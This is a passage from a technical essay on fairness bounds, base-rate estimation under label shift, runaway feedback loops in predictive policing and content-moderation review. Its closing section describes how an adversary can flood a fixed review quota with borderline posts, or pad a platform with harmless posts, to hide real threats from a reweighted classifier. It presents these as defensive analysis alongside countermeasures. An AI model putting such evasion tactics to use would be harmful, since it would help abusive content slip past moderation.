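| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

If the lender approves 40% of each group, it refuses some people in A who would repay and approves some in B who wouldn't. If A made up a tenth of applicants, approving 30% of each group would give an overall error rate of 2%, but all the errors would fall on A, where one applicant in five would get the wrong decision.

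*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) extends the bound to numerical predictions. If one group's true exam marks average 10 points higher than another's, and a model must predict the same distribution of marks for both, its average errors in the two groups add up to at least 10 points.

Without imposed rates, the outputs may not reproduce the true difference between groups either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with the same base rates of 50% and 30% and an imperfect but calibrated score. At a common threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 26.7% in A and 9.3% in B, and the system misses 28.2% of actual positives in A and 52.6% in B. These rates imply that the system selects about 49% of A and 21% of B, a gap of 28 points, while the base rates differ by 20.

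Lowering B's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates close to A's. The system then selects about 41% of B, but the precision of those selections falls from 68.5% to about 54%. Like Meta's lower threshold for comments in the Palestinian territories, this threshold lets the system act on weaker evidence for one group.

Equal error rates are a different requirement from equal output rates. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, then, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows,

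gap in output rates = gap in base rates × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

When two groups have different base rates but the same true and false positive rates, their output rates can be equal only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, so the decisions carry no information. Requiring equal error rates as well as parity therefore reduces accuracy much more than requiring parity alone. For two equally large groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, parity alone allows an overall error rate as low as 10%. Adding equal error rates raises the minimum to 40%, which a lender could match by rejecting every applicant.

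### When the records are biased

The bound applies to whatever answer is recorded as correct in the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares the gap in its example to the gap in arrest data between heavily and lightly policed communities. Arrest records depend on where the police look as well as on who breaks the law.

Suppose records show that 50% of people in group A and 30% in group B committed some offence, but the true rate is 50% in both, because the records miss two out of every five offenders in B. A system that identified every offender correctly would satisfy demographic parity, but it would appear to be wrong about 20% of the people in B when measured against the records. A system that reproduced the records exactly would appear perfect but would be wrong about those same people. In this case, parity does not reduce true accuracy, and the measured loss of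 accuracy comes from errors in the records.

The true rates may differ even if the records are biased. If the records missed only one in four offenders in B, the true rate there would be 40%, and parity would still force error rates that add up to at least 10 points. The records could also understate a real difference.

Settling a particular case requires measuring the outcome in both groups without relying on the process that may be biased. A tax authority could audit people at random instead of counting only the cases its inspectors chose to pursue. An exam board could have examiners re-mark old scripts without knowing who wrote them. With 200 random cases from each group, an estimate of a true 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about nine points, small enough to distinguish it from no gap.

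When random checks aren't possible, other evidence can help. If recorded crime rises in an area after the police add patrols, while surveys of victims show no change, the records probably partly reflect policing. If students from one group do better at university than others with the same A-level grades, those grades may have understated their ability. Such comparisons are weaker than random checks because surveys and university marks can also be biased. The exams that Ofqual offered in autumn 2020 couldn't show whether its model had been fair, since the students most likely to take them were those hoping to improve a grade.

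An accurate record can still reflect unequal treatment. Ofqual thought that gaps in achievement in England probably reflect differences in social and educational opportunity. It intended its model neither to narrow nor to widen them, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues, however, that grades based on past exam performance reproduce systemic biases even if the algorithm passes a test of fairness between groups. Re-marking old exam scripts could show whether the past grades were accurate, but whether a university should admit students at equal rates to make up for unequal schooling is a policy choice. The bound gives the minimum error that equal rates would produce.

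## Acting when the base rate is uncertain

An operator rarely knows a base rate exactly. If the estimate could be off by half, forcing the outputs to match it may do more harm than leaving them unadjusted. Looser constraints let the data outweigh a poor estimate, but they also correct the outputs less when the estimate is good.

### Alternatives to an exact match

The calibrated classifier from the earlier sections gives 10,000 posts scores that average 1%. The table shows the average after applying several kinds of constraint. Each constraint changes the scores only as much as needed to satisfy it.

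| Constraint | What the operator has to supply | Average score afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 2% | The base rate | 2% |
| Soft penalty for missing 2% | A likely rate and a strength | 1.4% (strength 100) or 1.9% (strength 1,000) |
| At least 0.5% | A rate that the true one surely exceeds | 1% |
| At most 0.8% | A rate that the true one surely stays below | 0.8% |
| Between 1.5% and 3% | Both limits | 1.5% |
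| Blend of an old rate of 2% (weight 70%) and a new estimate of 1% (weight 30%) | Two estimates and a weight | 1.7% |

A bound or range on the base rate changes the scores only when their average falls outside it. The smallest adjustment that satisfies the constraint then moves the average to the nearest permitted value. Like ACE's lower bound on disagreement, a bound on the base rate is wrong only if it excludes the true value, but a range wide enough to be safe may never correct anything.

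The soft penalty here grows with the square of the gap between the average score and the target. The best solution still adds one constant to the log-odds of every post, and that constant is

constant = strength × (target − average score)

At a strength of 100, the average settles at 1.42% and the constant is 0.58, which multiplies all the odds by 1.8. An exact match would multiply them by 3.3.

An operator can also apply a penalty to the estimate of the base rate. Kimura does this for many classes at once, pulling the estimated shares of similar classes towards each other. As cases accumulate, the data gain weight and the penalty's weight stays about the same, so a mistaken belief about which classes are similar matters less. On CIFAR-100, with classes of very uneven size, the errors in the estimated shares added up to 0.22, compared with 0.71 for the best of four methods without the penalty.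 The method also returns a probability distribution over the shares, which shows how uncertain each estimate is.

### Updating a rate with 200 labels

With two classes, uncertainty about the base rate is usually represented by a Beta distribution, because its two parameters work like counts of labelled cases. A Beta(4, 196) prior gives the operator's existing knowledge the same weight as 200 labelled posts, 4 of them violations, so its mean is 2%. To update the prior, the operator adds the number of newly labelled violations to the first parameter and the number of newly labelled non-violations to the second.

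Suppose a random sample of 200 new posts contains 10 violations, or 5%. The posterior is Beta(14, 386), with a mean of 14 / 400, or 3.5%. The table shows how the posterior changes with the strength of the prior, measured in posts, when the prior mean is fixed at 2%.

| Prior | Strength | Weight on the old rate | New rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 49) | 50 | 20% | 4.4% | 2.2–7.3% |
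| Beta(4, 196) | 200 | 50% | 3.5% | 1.9–5.5% |
| Beta(20, 980) | 1,000 | 83% | 2.5% | 1.7–3.5% |
| Beta(200, 9,800) | 10,000 | 98% | 2.1% | 1.8–2.3% |

The sample is strong evidence against the old rate. If 2% of posts broke the rules, fewer than one in a hundred samples of this size would contain 10 or more violations. But the estimate from the strongest prior hardly changes, and its interval is the narrowest. An operator who labelled 10,000 posts last year is justified in using that prior only if the rate can't have changed since. If it may have changed, the old labels should count for less, perhaps only as much as 200 new ones.

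The interval also shows which decisions depend on the uncertain rate. Suppose the old scores assumed a base rate of 2%, only the base rate has changed, and the operator flags posts that are more likely than not to break the rules. With the Beta(4, 196) prior, the operator should flag posts with old scores above 0.51 at both ends of the interval and should not flag posts below 0.26 at either end. Human reviewers could concentrate on the posts in between.

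### Online updating

Labels are expensive, so several methods update the base rate from classifier scores alone as cases arrive. The simplest version uses the current rate to correct each new post's score by Bayes' rule, then moves the rate slightly towards the corrected score. If the rate is 2%, the corrected score is 60% and the step size is 0.01, the new rate is 2% + 0.01 × (60% − 2%), or 2.58%. A post with a score of zero would instead lower the rate from 2% to 1.98%. The rate stops drifting when it equals the average corrected score, and the EM algorithm of Saerens and colleagues stops at the same point.

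A larger step lets the estimate adapt faster but makes it noisier. With a step of 5%, the estimate closes nine-tenths of the gap after a sudden change in about 45 cases. But it averages over only about 40 recent cases, so at a base rate of 3%, its standard error would be about 2.7 percentage points even with perfect labels. A step of 0.1% lowers the standard error to about 0.4 points but takes about 2,300 cases to close the same share of the gap.

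Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, extend this approach to many classes. The Dirichlet distribution is the equivalent of the Beta distribution for more than two classes, with one count for each class. In simplified form, their method works as follows:

1. Start with equal shares for all classes.
2. Correct the classifier's probabilities for the next image, using the current shares.
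3. Add the corrected probabilities to the counts, and divide by the total to get new shares.
4. Rescale the counts so that the largest equals a chosen constant.

Without the last step, the counts would keep growing and new images would matter less and less. A larger constant makes the estimates more accurate but slower to converge.

Hu and Barria tested the method on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using test sets whose class shares were uneven and differed from the uneven shares in the training data. The estimates settled after 1,500 to 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and after 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet, or about 10 to 20 images per class. In the most uneven ImageNet test, correcting the classifier with the online estimates gave 52.2% accuracy, compared with 52.8% for a version that processed the whole test set repeatedly. Because the class shares stayed fixed within each test, these results don't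 show how well the method follows a changing rate.

In *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, Alsulaimawi (2026) tested a method for estimating a changing base rate. The method blends the corrected score of the latest case with the share of the last 100 cases that look more typical of the rare class than of the common one. It then moves the old estimate 5% of the way towards the blend, by at most two percentage points at a time. When the simulated base rate jumped from 3% to 12%, the estimate lagged by about 30 to 50 cases.

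The share of recent cases that look typical of the rare class is a plain count of flags, so it has the bias described earlier. The cap is also loose for rare classes, because two steps could move an estimate from 3% to 7%. An error of a given size matters most at low rates, because the threshold depends on the odds. Estimating 0.5% when the true rate is 1% doubles the evidence a post needs before the system flags it, while estimating 19.5% instead of 20% raises it by only 3%.

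The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) is incremental, but it is not online because it must sort the whole batch by confidence before it starts. It counts the predicted labels of the most confident cases to get initial class shares, then takes the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence. It corrects each prediction with the current shares and adds the resulting label to the count. Zhang and colleagues leave data streams to future work.

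They compared the method with EM and a regularised form of adjusted counting on CIFAR-10. The table shows the mean squared error in estimating the ratio of new to old class shares, averaged over 50 extreme shifts, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration.

| Scores | Incremental method | EM | Adjusted counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncalibrated | 0.0126 | 0.0141 | 0.0053 |
| Calibrated, with an offset for each class | 0.0021 | 0.0032 | 0.0047 |

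Better estimates did not reliably lead to better decisions. After extreme shifts, correcting the classifier with the estimated class shares raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered average recall across classes, because the classifier missed more cases from rare classes. After milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed.

All three methods assume label shift. To test what happens when that assumption fails, Alsulaimawi added noise to the features of cases in a mammography dataset. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.82 to 0.61 and kept falling as the noise increased. In the running example, an online form of EM would reach the same wrong estimates that ordinary EM gave under covariate and concept shift.

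### Signs of a wrong rate

The constant that makes the scores meet the target provides a simple check for problems. Under label shift, if the target is right, this constant equals the log-odds of the new base rate minus the log-odds of the old one. If the required constant is very different, the target is wrong, the scores are badly calibrated, or something other than the base rate has changed. The table applies this check to the running example, which starts with a base rate of 1%.

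| What happened | Assumed rate | True rate | Constant needed | Constant expected under label shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations doubled | 2% | 2% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Nothing | 2% | 1% | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| Suspicious posts of every kind doubled | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.70 |
| A new rule permitted the violations in the top group | 1% | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |

The check misses the last case completely. The scores still average 1%, so an operator who keeps the old rate sees a perfect match.

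A random sample of freshly labelled posts can reveal that error, provided the labellers apply the new rule. But small samples often miss moderate changes. If the assumed rate is 1%, a sample of 200 should contain about two violations, and six or more would be surprising. If the true rate doubled to 2%, only about one sample in five would contain six or more. Labelling mistakes can also create a false gap between the assumed and measured rates, or hide a real one.

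Labelling posts just above and just below the threshold tests whether the threshold is in the right place. In the surge described earlier, the harm from each kind of error meant that the threshold should be where 80% of posts are violations, but 95% of posts at the old threshold were now violations. Finding about 95 violations in 100 posts near the threshold would therefore show that it was too high. This check can't detect a new kind of violation that scores close to zero, because none of those posts are near the threshold.

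An operator can also test whether label shift alone explains the new scores. Under label shift, the new distribution of scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for violating and harmless posts, so the number of posts at each score should imply the same base rate. In the covariate-shift example, the number of posts with a score of 0.8 implies a base rate of 2.3%, but the number with a score of zero implies about 30%, so label shift can't be the whole explanation.

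Such a test cannot detect a change if the scores still look like a plausible mixture. When people posted 400 videos to condemn violence in the earlier example, the scores were identical to those in a real surge of violations. The test can also flag changes too small to matter, because with millions of posts even a trivial departure from label shift is statistically significant. Kimura cites work in which detectors without calibrated uncertainty often raised confident false alarms.

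### Checking only what the system flags

These checks fail if reviewers see only flagged posts. The number of violations they confirm can't exceed the number of flags, so no one can tell from their records that the assumed rate is too low.

Suppose an operator correctly assumes that 1% of 10,000 daily posts break the rules and has the calibrated classifier flag 100 posts. Reviewers find 50 violations among them. The operator takes 50 as the total number of violations and has the classifier flag 50 posts the next day, of which 40 are violations. The day after, it flags 40 and reviewers find 32. The recorded rate keeps falling towards zero, although the true rate is still 1%.

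Predictive policing has a similar problem. Police use software to forecast where crime will occur, send patrols there, and feed what the patrols find back into the software. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. Some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

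Lum and Isaac then simulated a year in which police recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in those places. The 20% is an assumption, and the survey gives only an estimate of who used drugs in Oakland. But HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that the feedback doesn't depend on those estimates, because even representative records become unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols.

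*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for one of two areas. Every day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and visits the area it stands for. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Suppose patrols visit two areas in proportion to their past crime records, and a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. If the areas start with equal records, B produces 11/21 of the new ones, or 52%, which is its fair share. But once B has 52% of all records, it gets 52% of the visits and produces about 55% of the new records. Ensign and colleagues prove that nearly all patrols eventually go to B. If both areas have the same crime rate, the final split depends on the starting records and on chance. Adding crimes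 that residents report reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

Sending the officer to a random area each day would reveal the true rates. The system can also discard a larger share of the records from areas that get more visits. If the officer goes to B 90% of the time and to A 10% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes found in B and 10% of those found in A. The chance of a visit multiplied by the chance of keeping a crime found there is then 0.09 in both areas, so the new balls reflect the crime rates. This is the same principle as inverse-probability weighting.

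In simulations based on two Oakland areas, the uncorrected urn model sent all patrols to the area with more drug crime, whose fair share was 56.7%. With the correction, that area's share settled near 56.7%. Applying the same correction to PredPol's input records also moved its predictions close to the right shares, though they remained noisy. The correction assumes that patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is, and it can't supply records from an area that nobody visits.

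In moderation, labeling a small random sample of unflagged posts has the same effect as random patrols. Suppose that out of 10,000 posts a day, the system flags 50, of which 40 are violations, and misses another 60 violations. Reviewers also label 100 random unflagged posts a day. In a month they find about 18 violations among 3,000 posts, which suggests that the system misses between 35 and 94 a day. This range is wide, but it rules out the recorded violation rate of 0.4% as the true rate.

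### Flooding a fixed quota

An adversary who knows that a platform reviews a fixed number of posts can use up the quota. Suppose reviewers can check 100 posts a day, and the system normally sends them 80, of which 30 are serious threats. A group then publishes 400 borderline insults that receive similar scores. The queue grows to 480 posts. If the reviewers pick 100 at random, they see about 6 of the 30 threats.

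| | Posts in the queue | Posts reviewed | Serious threats reviewed | Serious threats missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 80 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Flooded day | 480 | 100 | about 6 | about 24 |

If the insults score higher than the threats, the reviewers may see no threats. A random sample of 50 of the 380 unreviewed posts would reveal the problem, since it would contain about three threats. Finding the other 21 would take more reviewers or a better order of review. The platform could rank posts by the harm they might do as well as by their probability of breaking a rule, reserve review slots for the most serious categories, and group near-identical posts so that one decision covers many.

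An adversary can defeat a system that corrects its scores for the base rate by adding plainly harmless posts. Suppose the adversary adds 10,000 posts with a score of zero to the original 10,000. The true base rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and Bayes reweighting roughly halves the estimated odds that each post breaks the rules. The 50 posts that scored 0.8 now score 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 no longer flags them, although they are as likely to break the rules as before. The reweighting fails because the adversary has changed what harmless posts typically look like, not just how many there are. Estimating the rate separately for new and established accounts would limit the damage if the extra posts came from new accounts, but not if the adversary had taken over old ones.
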